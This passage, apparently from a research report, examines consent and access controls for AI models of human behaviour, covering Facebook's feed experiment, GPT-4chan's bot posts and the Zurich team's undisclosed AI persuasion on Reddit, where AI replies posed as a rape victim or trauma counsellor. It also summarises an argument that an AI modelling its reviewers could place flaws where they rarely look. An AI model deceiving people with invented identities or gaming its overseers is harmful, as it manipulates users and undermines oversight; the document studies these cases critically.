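| Aaru | It uses public and licensed data, including customer calls | Calls about a product or service became material for simulations | The comparison with EY's survey, and a public election forecast that failed |

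Consent worked badly in Kogan's project because each participant could expose hundreds of other people. A participant who read all the terms could decide about her own data, but she could not fairly decide for her friends. Her friends could have kept their data from being shared only by changing a Facebook setting that many of them probably didn't know about.

Checks on customers were weak even where researchers took their promises to participants seriously. If Kogan's account is right, Stillwell refused to hand over his participants' records but was willing to sell predictions to the same political firm. This kept his promise to his participants but would not have protected the voters whose personalities he would have been predicting, because the promise did not cover them.

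Simile and Aaru will have to decide what to allow if a political campaign or a government wants to test messages on simulated voters. A rule against deceiving people or discouraging them from voting would be more reasonable than refusing all political customers, because testing a leaflet about tax is a normal part of politics and a total ban would also exclude charities and election officials. Observer describes Simile's customers and ambitions but mentions no such rules. Simile could enforce some if it keeps the model on its own computers and asks customers how they plan to use the results.

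GoLaxy has little reason to check its customers in this way, because they pay it to influence opinion for the state. Ohlberg therefore advises foreign universities to consider the Academy's work on online manipulation before they agree to joint research. This may keep some expertise and money out of such projects, but Chinese researchers can still read published methods as easily as Cambridge Analytica did.

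Scrutiny came late in both political cases. Journalists reported on Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data in December 2015, a year and a half after the contract. Cambridge Analytica certified to Facebook in 2017 that it had deleted the data, but the ICO found that the company's staff were unsure how well the deletion had worked. GoLaxy's activities in Hong Kong in 2020 became public only five years later.

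Commercial simulation companies could make scrutiny easier without revealing their customers' secrets. For example, Simile could publish its predictions for a Gallup poll before Gallup interviews anyone, and afterwards report its errors alongside those of a simple guess. Voters and customers would then have some idea of how much these companies can predict about them.

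## Prototypes tried on people who did not know

Researchers sometimes take a prototype out of the laboratory themselves and try it on people who haven't agreed to take part. Facebook, a YouTuber and a team linked to the University of Zurich have each done this.

### Facebook's altered news feeds

For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed which friends' posts appeared in the feeds of 689,003 people. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) tested whether emotions spread between people who only read each other's posts. Software labelled a post positive or negative if it contained at least one word from the corresponding list. It then hid some positive posts from one group of users and some negative posts from another. Each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user's ID number.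 Two control groups had a similar share of posts hidden at random. Users could still find the hidden posts on their friends' pages.

The researchers then counted the emotional words in what the users themselves wrote.

| What Facebook reduced | Positive words, in percentage points | Negative words, in percentage points | Amount written, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive posts | down 0.1 | up 0.04 | 96.7% |
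| Negative posts | up 0.06 | down 0.07 | 99.7% |

A fall of 0.1 points is one fewer positive word in every thousand. The largest of these effects had a Cohen's d of 0.02, a tenth of what psychologists usually call a small effect. Kramer and his co-authors argue that small effects add up on a site of Facebook's size, where even the weakest one would have changed hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

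It is less clear that anyone's mood changed. A post that says "not happy" contains a positive word, and people may copy their friends' tone without feeling any different. The researchers argue that copying can't explain why negative words rose when Facebook hid positive posts. But hiding positive posts makes the rest of the feed more negative on average, so copying could still be part of the reason.

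Nobody asked the users for permission, but Kramer and colleagues wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data use policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell University, where Hancock worked and Guillory had been a graduate student, decided that its ethics board did not need to review the study because Facebook had run it and Hancock saw only the results. In a statement reproduced in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review*, Cornell said the two academics had only joined initial discussions, analysed results and helped to write the paper, but the paper credits all three authors with designing the research.

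Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019) report in *Unexpected expectations* that one of the researchers received hundreds of worried emails after the press picked up the story. In July 2014 the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, responded with *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, a formal warning to readers that stops short of a retraction. He accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the American federal rules on research, but was concerned that it might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out. Facebook apologised that October (The Cornell Daily Sun, 2014).

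The Petrie-Flom Center (2014), a health-law centre at Harvard, pointed out that there would have been no controversy if Facebook had run the same test for its own purposes and kept the results to itself. If companies are criticised only for the experiments they publish, they have a reason to stop publishing them.

Researchers have also studied the spread of emotions online without altering anyone's feed. Kramer co-authored one such study, published three months earlier. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) found that rain changed the emotional tone of Facebook users' posts, and also of posts by their friends in cities where it wasn't raining. In *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, Ferrara and Yang (2015) observed what a sample of Twitter users read and wrote for a week. Observation is usually weaker evidence of cause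 than an experiment, but rain comes fairly close to a random treatment.

### GPT-4chan

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, fine-tuned a public language model to write like the users of 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which is notorious for racist abuse. According to *Automated Trolling*, he trained the model, GPT-4chan, on a public collection of more than 134 million posts from that board. He then set up bots that used the model to post on the same board.

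The bots wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, 15,000 of them within 24 hours, according to The Gradient. By Kilcher's count, those 15,000 were over a tenth of all posts on the board that day. Users were confused at first, but many soon concluded from the rate of posting that they were dealing with a bot.

No ethics committee seems to have reviewed the trial, and it had no obvious hypothesis or control group. Kilcher defended it in remarks quoted by Fortune (2022), saying that people on the board were still discussing what happens when AI systems mix with humans. He was also impressed that GPT-4chan did better than other models on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, though The Gradient describes the difference as slight. He could have run this standard test without posting anything to 4chan.

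He also released the weights, the code for running the model and a website where anyone could try it, but not the code for the bots. Hugging Face initially left the weights up and disabled only the feature for using the model in a browser. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, explained in a statement quoted by the AI Incident Database that the field could learn from seeing what a model trained on such data would do. The company later disabled downloads too. AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank* reports that more than 1,000 users had downloaded the model by then.

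The argument continued on the model's Hugging Face page, *ykilcher/gpt-4chan*. One commenter wanted the weights to go only to vetted applicants, as happens with some medical databases. Kilcher asked his critics to name a concrete harm that GPT-4chan made possible and that older public models, or a simple list of swear words, did not. Since the base model and the training posts were already public, this is a fair question about the added risk of releasing the weights, but it is a poor defence of the trial. The people on the board had to deal with 30,000 fake posts whether or not somebody else could have sent them.

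### The Zurich experiment

The Zurich team built a system much closer to a propagandist's tool. It inferred people's traits, wrote many drafts and picked the one most likely to persuade. The team tried it on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members. People there post opinions for others to argue against, and award a symbol called a delta to any reply that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the team posted AI-written replies from 34 accounts without disclosing that an AI had written them.

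The researchers have stayed anonymous, but their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), explains the method. Software filtered out posts that required knowledge of recent events, then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions:

- generic, in which the models saw only the post;
- personalised, in which another model first read the person's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics;
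- community-aligned, in which the replies came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on earlier replies that had won deltas.

The models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post. Another model compared these in a knockout tournament, and one of the accounts posted the winner after a random delay, usually about 15 minutes. The researchers say one of them checked every reply for harmful content.

The Decoder gives the totals as 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. The draft, written before the trial ended, covers 1,061 posts. It leaves out 583 that were no longer on the forum, and reports these results for the other 478:

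| Replies | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Written by ordinary users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

Many of the replies relied on invented experience. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) list an AI that posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators released with Reddit's permission. The AI claimed a personal identity, such as a profession, a nationality or being a survivor of something, in 42.9% of them. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to sort the comments, and found no systematic errors when they checked 100 of its decisions about identity.

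### What the university allowed

In April 2024, a University of Zurich researcher submitted the project to a faculty ethics committee along with three other studies, none of which used AI bots. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the committee called the project "exceptionally challenging". It advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with Reddit's rules. The team did neither, and the university told 404 Media that the advice was not legally binding, according to *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

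The moderators also say that the committee had authorised arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers switched to personalised and fine-tuned arguments without consulting it again. The lead researcher had left the university in September 2024, before the trial began. The university therefore says the researchers are responsible, although their draft cites the approval of the university's committee.

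The researchers told the moderators about the trial in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university and asked for a public apology, an internal review and help preventing publication. They told the forum's users about the trial on 26 April. The committee gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities before experiments. But it judged the risks minimal and said it had no power to stop publication.

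Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the trial "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. The researchers then apologised and decided not to publish. Zurich's data protection commissioner had also expressed concern about the profiling. As of late 2026, neither the commissioner, Reddit nor the university seems to have announced a final outcome.

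The decision not to publish kept very little secret, because Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) links to a saved copy of the draft, which includes the whole procedure. The decision did deny the researchers a reward for breaking the rules, as the moderators wanted, but other scientists lost the chance to check a full account of the results.

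### How much the persuasion rates prove

The draft's figures probably show that the AI was persuasive. Dropping more than half of the posts could have inflated its success rate, for example if people who delete their posts are less open to persuasion. But if the three groups were about equal in size, the remaining 478 posts produced about 70 deltas. Even if the dropped posts had produced none, the AI's success rate across all 1,061 posts would have been 6.6%, more than twice the ordinary users' rate. The personalised replies also did better than about 98% of the forum's most experienced persuaders.

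The trial provides much weaker evidence about why the replies worked. Ordinary users wrote one reply each, while each AI reply was the best of 16, and no human volunteers worked under the same conditions. The researchers also didn't compare replies that invented a life story with replies that stuck to arguments. A made-up account of abuse may persuade because readers believe it, and an honest chatbot would not have that advantage. The public archive doesn't identify which condition produced each comment, so outsiders can't fully make the comparison either.

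Nor could the trial establish whether profiling people helped. With about 160 posts in each group, the gap between 18.0% and 16.8% amounts to roughly two deltas. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For these two rates, n is about 15,600, so the most intrusive part of the experiment was nearly a hundred times too small to detect its apparent benefit.

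The researchers also report that no user ever raised the suspicion that an AI had written the comments, and treat this as a sign that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities. This is weak evidence because the forum's rules discourage such accusations, and the moderators had to reassure users that they could discuss the fake accounts without breaking them. Reddit's own systems did better than the users, and the company had already removed 21 of the 34 accounts when the moderators published their list.

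### Whether the danger justified the deception

The researchers defended the trial by arguing that anyone can already get these capabilities. In a statement quoted in Digital Money Box's *Zurich Uni’s secret AI experiment manipulated Redditors’ opinions*, they said that malicious actors could exploit these capabilities at scale for far more dangerous purposes. They also argued that earlier studies might not reflect everyday behaviour because they relied on paid participants who knew that researchers were watching.

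This argument has some merit. The Zurich team used commercial and open-weight models that a propagandist could also use, so the trial gave attackers few new abilities. Platforms also need to know how such accounts perform outside a laboratory. But users of r/changemyview ask strangers to change their minds, so the team didn't have to win their attention first, as most propagandists do. The trial therefore reveals little about unsolicited propaganda.

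The availability of the tools also doesn't settle whether it was ethical for the researchers to deceive people. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" on Bluesky. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, is more measured in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). She would allow research without prior consent if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question and the knowledge is worth having. She would also require that participants be told about the study as soon as possible and be able to withdraw their data. She thinks the fake trauma therapist probably took the trial out of the low-risk category, though she admits she might not have foreseen this as a committee member.

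Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission, much as a researcher asks a school's administration before studying its pupils. The moderators say they would have refused. They have helped with many other studies, and a refusal would only have sent the team to look for another forum or another design. Both points weigh against the objection, which supporters of the trial could raise, that a few volunteers should not have a veto over research that matters to everybody.

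The harm also extends beyond the people who received a reply. In *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025) compare such trials to medical studies that deliberately infect healthy volunteers. Doctors in those studies use the lowest effective dose and try to stop the infection from spreading. A persuasion study could similarly ban invented traumas and take account of everyone who reads the replies. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worries that the forum may not be able to serve its purpose if members suspect they are arguing with bots.

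The fake replies could also contaminate research. OpenAI has used a downloaded copy of r/changemyview to test how persuasive its models are. A future copy might include hundreds of AI-written replies that look like examples of human persuasion. Scientists can remove them because the Zurich team shared a list of its accounts, but a hostile group would not provide one.

### Ways to ask first

Participants can agree to a study without knowing every detail of it. In Hackenburg and colleagues' debating experiments, people gave informed consent but did not know whether their partner was a human or an AI. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes a similar experiment in which participants learned the persuader's identity at the end. For *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers warned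 participants beforehand that some information might be inaccurate, and corrected the false claims before participants left.

A team could bring this approach to a real forum. With the moderators' agreement, it could invite members to join a study in which an AI would write some of the replies to their posts over several months. Members would learn which ones only at the end. Human volunteers would also reply to some of the same members' posts and, like the AI, choose the best of several drafts. Neither the volunteers nor the AI could invent a life story. A questionnaire a month later would show whether the changes of opinion had lasted, which a delta does not show.

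If the true rates were 2.7% for people and 16.8% for the AI, the formula suggests such a study would need only about 66 posts per group, although a careful team would collect more because the formula is rough for small samples. Measuring a small benefit from personalisation would still take thousands of posts. The main drawback is that volunteers would be watching for AI and might be harder to persuade than people who suspect nothing. The team could estimate the size of this effect by telling some volunteers to expect an AI in most conversations and others to expect one only rarely, provided both statements were true.

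Researchers can't always get consent from everyone a field experiment affects, but they can still avoid most of the deception. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), researchers used bot accounts to give awards to Reddit users without asking them first. They stated in the bots' profiles that the accounts existed to give awards, but not that this was an experiment. When the study is published, they plan to explain it in a public post, because they think private messages would mean little to people who have forgotten the award. Many of those people will never see the post, which is easier to accept when they were given an unexpected award than if they had been told a false story about rape.

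Researchers can test whether AI accounts escape detection without an unsuspecting audience. Reddit could let a research team run AI accounts in a closed forum of volunteers, apply its usual detection software and count how many accounts the software catches.

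## Which access controls would have stopped which cases

A laboratory that wants to share a model or data set with only some people can choose from seven main controls. Under several of them, the user receives a complete copy and the laboratory relies on the user's good behaviour afterwards.

| Control | What the laboratory checks | What the user receives | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
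| Research-only licence | Nothing before the download | A full copy, with conditions on its use | The user ignores the conditions and nobody notices |
| Click-through gate | That the user has filled in a form and accepted the terms | A full copy | The user gives a false name |
| Vetting | The applicant's identity, employer and purpose | A full copy | An approved person passes it on |
| Hosted access with logging | The user's account and requests | Answers from the model | An intruder copies the files, or a harmful request looks like an honest one |
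| Secure room | The user, the project and any results before they leave | The results of an analysis | Personal details leave inside a result |
| Marked copies | Whose copy has turned up in the wrong place | A full copy containing a hidden code | Later changes to the file erase the code |
| Staged release | What happened at the previous stage | A small version or limited access, then more | Somebody leaks or rebuilds the model during an early stage |

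### Licences, gates and vetting

A licence works best on organisations that have something to lose, such as a hospital whose lawyers will read the terms before anyone installs a model. A fraud gang will ignore it. PsychAdapter, by Huy Vu and colleagues, is a set of add-ons that make a language model write like somebody with a chosen personality or level of depression. It comes under an OpenRAIL licence, which lets people use and alter a model freely except for listed purposes. Terms such as "research only" are also vague. An advertising company's research department could test slogans on simulated customers and sincerely call it research.

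Hugging Face lets a laboratory require users to fill in a form before they download its files. Some laboratories ask only for contact details and agreement to the terms. Others ask for a full legal name and date of birth, or require a university email address, and have a member of the laboratory approve each request. Even the simplest form gives the laboratory a list of people to contact if a participant withdraws or the model turns out to be inaccurate for some group.

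Vetting can establish that an applicant works at a university and has a sensible project, but not whether she will keep her laptop secure or what her students will do. The myPersonality exposure began with an approved lecturer, and the LLaMA leak probably began with somebody Meta had approved.

### The number of key holders

The formula for accounts on a university's computers also works for people who hold copies or logins. For k independent holders, each with a chance p per year of exposing a copy, the chance of at least one exposure in t years is

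1 − (1 − p)ᵏᵗ

With 280 holders, about as many people as registered for the myPersonality data, a yearly chance of 0.1% each and four years, this gives

1 − 0.999¹¹²⁰ ≈ 67%

The 0.1% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The chance of exposure falls to 11% at 0.01% and is close to certain at 1%. The formula also assumes that everybody keeps access for all four years. If each login expired after one year, the chance would fall from 67% to 24%, so expiry dates can help a lot without excluding anyone.

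Shared credentials make the estimate less reliable, and usually too low. If each of the 280 holders gave their login to four students, 1,400 people could expose a login, and the chance of a leak over four years would be 99.6%. But colleagues who keep one login in a shared folder don't make independent mistakes, so they behave more like a single holder with a larger p. Sharing also makes a leak harder to deal with, because the laboratory can't tell from its records who used the login, or cancel one person's access without cutting off the others.

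### Keeping the files in the laboratory

A laboratory that hosts its model can respond after something goes wrong. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside tests found that an April 2025 update had made the model excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

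Laboratories can also use logs to detect misuse. CBS News reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and banned and reported the accounts. Misuse of a behaviour model would often be harder to recognise, because a health department and an anti-vaccination campaign could submit the same messages for ranking. The laboratory would have to know who had submitted them. The logs are also sensitive if they contain patients' diaries or customers' complaints.

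Banning a user from a hosted model works only if the laboratory keeps the weights private. Binz's project page for Centaur directs people without powerful hardware to a hosted version. Anyone banned from that version could still download the model, or use the copy that a commercial hosting company lists as *marcelbinz/Llama-3.1-Centaur-70B*.

Participants' data can be kept in a secure room, either a physical room or a remote connection that blocks downloads. A researcher analyses the records there, and staff check her results before she takes them away. For example, the staff might allow a table of average anxiety scores by region but remove a row that describes a single 34-year-old woman in a small town.

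Checking what a researcher takes out of the room works well for averages but much less well for AI models. If she trains a model on the records, it may consist of a hundred million numbers, and nobody can read through them to see whether it has memorised someone's posts. Staff could try to make the model repeat passages from the data, but a failed attempt wouldn't prove that it had memorised none. It is safer to keep the trained model in the room as well and let the researcher take out only its test results.

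### Marked copies and staged release

A laboratory can mark a model by making tiny changes to some of its weights, in a different pattern for each recipient. Nine binary digits are enough to tell 280 recipients apart, because they give 512 possible codes. The laboratory would repeat the code many times so that some of it survives if a user compresses the file. It can mark a data set by adding a different invented participant to each copy, then see which one turns up online.

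Marking each recipient's copy of a model makes careful recipients more careful, but two recipients who compare their copies can find the differences and remove them. A mark identifies whose copy leaked but not who leaked it, and the recipient may be the victim of a theft. If the thief uses the model privately, the laboratory never sees the mark.

A staged release gives a laboratory time to learn before it does something irreversible. The laboratory might first give twenty research groups hosted access, then give vetted applicants the weights, and finally let anyone download them. Casper and colleagues note that developers can watch for unexpected uses during the early stages and change their safeguards or plans. The laboratory should decide beforehand what would halt the release. For a persuasion model, this could be a finding that it helps untrained users choose much more effective scam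 messages than an ordinary chatbot does. Without such a rule, the laboratory may proceed to open release regardless of the test results.

### The recorded cases

The table rates these controls against eight cases from earlier sections. "Prevent" means a control would probably have stopped what happened, "delay" means it would have postponed it, and "document" means it would only have helped to show who was responsible. The entries are judgements about what would have happened, except where a control was in use.

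| Case | Licence or click-through gate | Vetting | Hosted access or secure room | Marked copies | Staged release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| myPersonality login, exposed until 2018 | None (in use) | None (in use) | Prevent | Document | None |
| MS-Celeb-1M, used after its 2019 withdrawal | None (in use) | Delay | Prevent | Document | None |
| NovelAI theft, 2022 | None | None | None (in use) | None | None |
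| LLaMA leak, 2023 | None (in use) | None (in use) | Prevent | Document | Delay |
| Mistral leak, 2024 | None | None | Prevent | Document (in use) | None (in use) |
| ChatBIT, 2024 | None (in use) | Delay | Delay | None | Delay |
| GPT-2 copy, 2019 | None | None | None | None | Delay (in use) |
| Cambridge Analytica, 2014 | None | Delay (in use) | None | None | None |

Keeping the files on the developers' own computers would have prevented four of the eight cases, and no other control would have prevented any. But Meta would have had to pay for the researchers' computing or charge them for it, and nobody could have adapted LLaMA to run on a laptop. Researchers who had to train their face-recognition models on Microsoft's computers might have gathered another set of photographs from the internet instead, again without consent.

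Hosting did not prevent the NovelAI leak, and it would not have helped in the GPT-2 and Cambridge Analytica cases, where people built substitutes for the original. David Stillwell's refusal to share the myPersonality data did not stop the Cambridge Analytica project, but it was still worthwhile because it protected the people who had trusted him.

The table leaves out the experiments on Facebook, 4chan and Reddit because the people who ran them were entitled to use the models they used. A company that hosts a model can refuse some requests, and its logs may help an investigation afterwards. But it usually can't tell whether a customer will show a generated reply to a consenting volunteer or post it on a public forum.

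### Chiron's research-only statement

Ye and colleagues write that Chiron is "for scientific research only", yet anyone can download it. A licence with the same wording would help only if they found out about misuse and could afford to sue.

Chiron's developers could have set different access rules for its parts, for example by leaving the measurement head, the small component that scores people's traits, out of the general release. Researchers could still have used Chiron to simulate experiments and predict survey answers, and vetted applicants could have asked for the head. This would only delay a determined user, who could train a new head on a few thousand essays by people who had taken personality tests, but it would stop casual users from scoring their colleagues with a ready-made tool. Tighter control makes most sense for any training records that contain real people's posts, since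 other scientists can check most of the paper's claims without them.

### The case for openness

All these controls also hinder honest people. A student in a poor country may have no institutional email address, and a critic may have to ask a model's makers for permission to test it. A laboratory that vets applicants could turn away the people most likely to find its mistakes.

Research on Psych-201, a collection of behavioural experiments with about 208,000 participants, depended on open models. According to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, researchers from more than 35 institutions helped to assemble the collection. They used it to compare base models, which have learned only to predict text, with the chatbots and reasoning models that developers make from them. The base models predicted people's answers better in nearly every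 comparison, and the gap has grown with each generation of models. The researchers could test this because the developers of Qwen, Llama and OLMo had released both kinds of model. Outsiders can't make the same comparison when a company offers only a finished chatbot.

Open weights can keep private writing off a company's computers. They can also lower costs, because an organisation can run a small model suited to its task instead of paying for a frontier model to do everything.

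In July 2026, many technology companies made a broader version of this case in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter urging American policymakers to support open-weight models. The number of signatories grew quickly. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 on the day of publication, CBS News later counted more than 70 companies, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gives 235 by 2 August.

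The companies argue that open weights increase competition, reduce dependence on a single supplier and let organisations keep control of their data. They admit that developers lose control of weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they oppose a ban. They also defend distillation as a normal technique and want the law to deal with unlawful copying separately. They add that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

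Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia sells the processors needed to run them, and Hugging Face distributes them. This doesn't make the arguments wrong, and the point about undetected failures is especially relevant to models that may misjudge whole groups of people. But the letter is mainly about general-purpose AI, so it supports a presumption in favour of openness more than a rule that every model should be open. A laboratory could accept nearly all of the letter's arguments and still withhold a model trained to find lonely people.

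### The marginal-risk test

Whether to withhold a particular model depends on how much harm its release would add. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's NTIA, counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater than the risk from the same kind of model kept closed, the risk from other technology such as search engines or simpler AI, and the risk from weights that are already public.

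The agency used this approach in July 2024 to advise the president on large open-weight models. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future, and recommended that the government monitor the risks. It excluded models with fewer than 10 billion weights, though it acknowledged that size is an imperfect guide to ability. OdysSim, with 8 billion, would have been outside its scope, but the three comparisons are still useful for smaller models.

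The first case is Chiron used to infer traits. Suppose a fraudster has posts by 10,000 people and wants to contact the 1,000 most anxious. Assume that scores follow bell curves and that Chiron estimates anxiety as accurately as it estimates traits on average, with a correlation of 0.390. The table shows how many of the 1,000 people chosen would be in the most anxious tenth by their own questionnaire answers.

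| How the fraudster chooses | Correctly chosen, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| At random | 100 |
| Unmodified Qwen, the open-weight model that Chiron is built on | about 230 |
| The best frontier model in Ye and colleagues' tests | about 240 |
| Chiron | about 260 |

Chiron would therefore find about 30 more anxious people than a model that the fraudster could already download. When Ye and colleagues changed irrelevant background details in a person's records, Chiron's scores moved by an average of 0.024 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.043 to 0.085 for the other models. That steadiness could help with untidy collections of posts. Older methods based on Facebook likes were about as accurate, although they need access to people's likes. A hosted version of Chiron could block somebody who submitted 10,000 strangers' posts, but the fraudster would then use Qwen. The marginal risk of releasing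 Chiron's trait scores still looks small.

OdysSim, which simulates how people talk and react, is a harder case. A fraud gang could have it play a thousand bank customers and rehearse a scam on them. Its training data cover 414 occupations and 86 personality types, so the gang could ask for a retired nurse or an impatient student. An ordinary chatbot can play these parts too, but tends to be too agreeable. The Psych-201 results suggest a base model is a fairer comparison, since it predicts people better than a chatbot does and anyone can download one.

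The first stage of OdysSim's training more than halved its perplexity on what people write, to 4.95 (lower is better). Zhou and colleagues report that UserLM, an earlier model of the same size made to imitate chatbot users, scored 8.38, and that even a version of OdysSim with 0.6 billion weights scored 7.35. The test conversations came from the same collection as the training data, so OdysSim's advantage would probably be smaller in a conversation about a frozen bank account.

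OdysSim thus adds more to what was already public than Chiron's trait scores do, but it is less clear that it adds much harm. Fraudsters already test their messages on real people at little cost, and the victims' replies are better evidence than a simulation. Rehearsing on the model would be most useful to a gang that gets only one chance, for example with the finance director of a large company. Withholding the model would also have limited effect, because its makers used public data and repeating its first stage of training would cost roughly $1,000. A few months of hosted access before the open release would have been a reasonable compromise, since outside researchers could have tested the model on scams.

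The test can miss a large total increase when laboratories apply it to one release after another. Suppose ten new models each raise the correlation with anxiety by 0.03, from 0.33 to 0.63. Each would help the fraudster find only about 15 to 22 more anxious people than the model before it, so each would pass. Together they would raise the number from about 230 to about 410. NTIA gives a related warning that the existence of other unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to release another. Laboratories could catch the total increase by also comparing each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the best open model of 2024.

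### Whether to build models of people at all

A model of human behaviour cannot leak if nobody builds it. In "Thoughts on Human Models" (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argue for avoiding some models of people, though their concern is the safety of very capable AI systems, not leaks. They want AI safety researchers to put more effort into systems that work without modelling humans, alongside the usual approach of teaching AI what people want.

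Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that the better an AI can predict the people who review its work, the less their approval proves. Suppose a city asks a very capable system to design its public transport, and the engineers who review the plan find it convincing. If the system knows nothing about people, the engineers' approval is good evidence that the plan is sound, because the system could hardly have shaped it to please them. If the system has an accurate model of the engineers, the plan may be convincing because the system has worked out what they like to see. It might also put a flaw where they rarely look. Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself deserve moral consideration.

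Keeping knowledge of people out of an AI system is difficult. Many useful tasks require some of it, and a system can pick it up indirectly from anything humans have made. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes a proposal to train an AI only on science, engineering and mathematics. Such a system might design a better battery, but it could do little in jobs that depend on understanding people.

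Language models make the second difficulty worse. Base models predict human behaviour well without specific training because they learned from text that people wrote. Removing a few psychology data sets would not change this. Casper and colleagues report that filtering training data can make a model more durably ignorant of a whole scientific field, but works less well for simple tendencies such as toxic language. Knowledge of people is harder to filter out than either, since it is in novels, news reports and most other writing.

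The full argument is too demanding for a psychology department. A model of how people choose between slot machines is the purpose of its research, and the department won't use it to design a transport system. But a narrower version is practical. An AI company could keep records of what persuades people out of the training data for general-purpose systems, particularly those whose work people will have to judge. A university could choose not to train a model that predicts which message will sway a given person if a study of average effects would answer its question. Other groups might still build such a model, but they would have to collect their own data, and the university would have no copy to protect.

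## What ethics review and law cover

Universities mostly decide for themselves how widely to share a behaviour model. Ethics boards, regulators and conference reviewers can impose some limits, but each is responsible for only part of a project, and usually none of them reviews the decision to put the model's weights online.

The imaginary psychology department recruited 4,000 volunteers for a study of vaccination messages. Suppose it adds data from older studies, trains its model and posts the weights, and a company then uses the model on its customers. In the table, a federal grant pays for the American version of the project.

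| Stage | Who must approve it in the United States | Who must approve it in the EU | Who can act afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting posts and questionnaires | An ethics board, unless an exemption applies | Usually a university ethics committee. The university also needs a legal basis for using the data | An American board can suspend the study. A European data protection authority can order the university to stop |
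| Adding data from older studies | Often nobody, once the university has confirmed an exemption | Often nobody, but data protection law still applies | The same bodies, if they find out |
| Training the model | Nobody separately | Nobody separately | A regulator, if the university obtained the data unlawfully |
| Publishing | A journal or conference approves the paper. Usually nobody approves the weights | The same | The hosting site can remove its own copy |
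| Using the model on customers | Usually nobody | Usually nobody, but the company must obey the AI Act and data protection law | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or European regulators |

### Research that needs no review

The main American protection for research participants is the Common Rule, a regulation that many federal agencies share. It requires approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee with at least one non-scientist and one member from outside the institution. An IRB can refuse a study or stop it later, whereas the Zurich committee's advice on the Reddit trial was not legally binding.

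The rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, pays for or otherwise regulates. The US Department of Health and Human Services once planned to cover nearly all research on people at any institution that received its research money. It dropped the plan because most of the nearly 100 commenters on this point were opposed and the department's own lawyers found no clear mandate for it (HHS, 1981). Some commenters thought compulsory review violated academic freedom or the First Amendment. Many universities review all their research anyway, but a company that tests messages with its own money usually doesn't have to seek review.

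Federally funded researchers can avoid full review when they reuse existing data. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) exempts such research if the information is publicly available. It also exempts the research if researchers record the information so that they can't readily identify anyone, and don't contact or try to re-identify the people involved.

*PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) is the kind of project that could use this exemption. It tested whether chatbots could predict how particular people would share private information, using the answers of 1,000 participants from five published studies that had all released their data for reuse. The best chatbot was right only 40.4% of the time. Under the Common Rule, researchers would not normally have to ask the participants for permission to simulate them.

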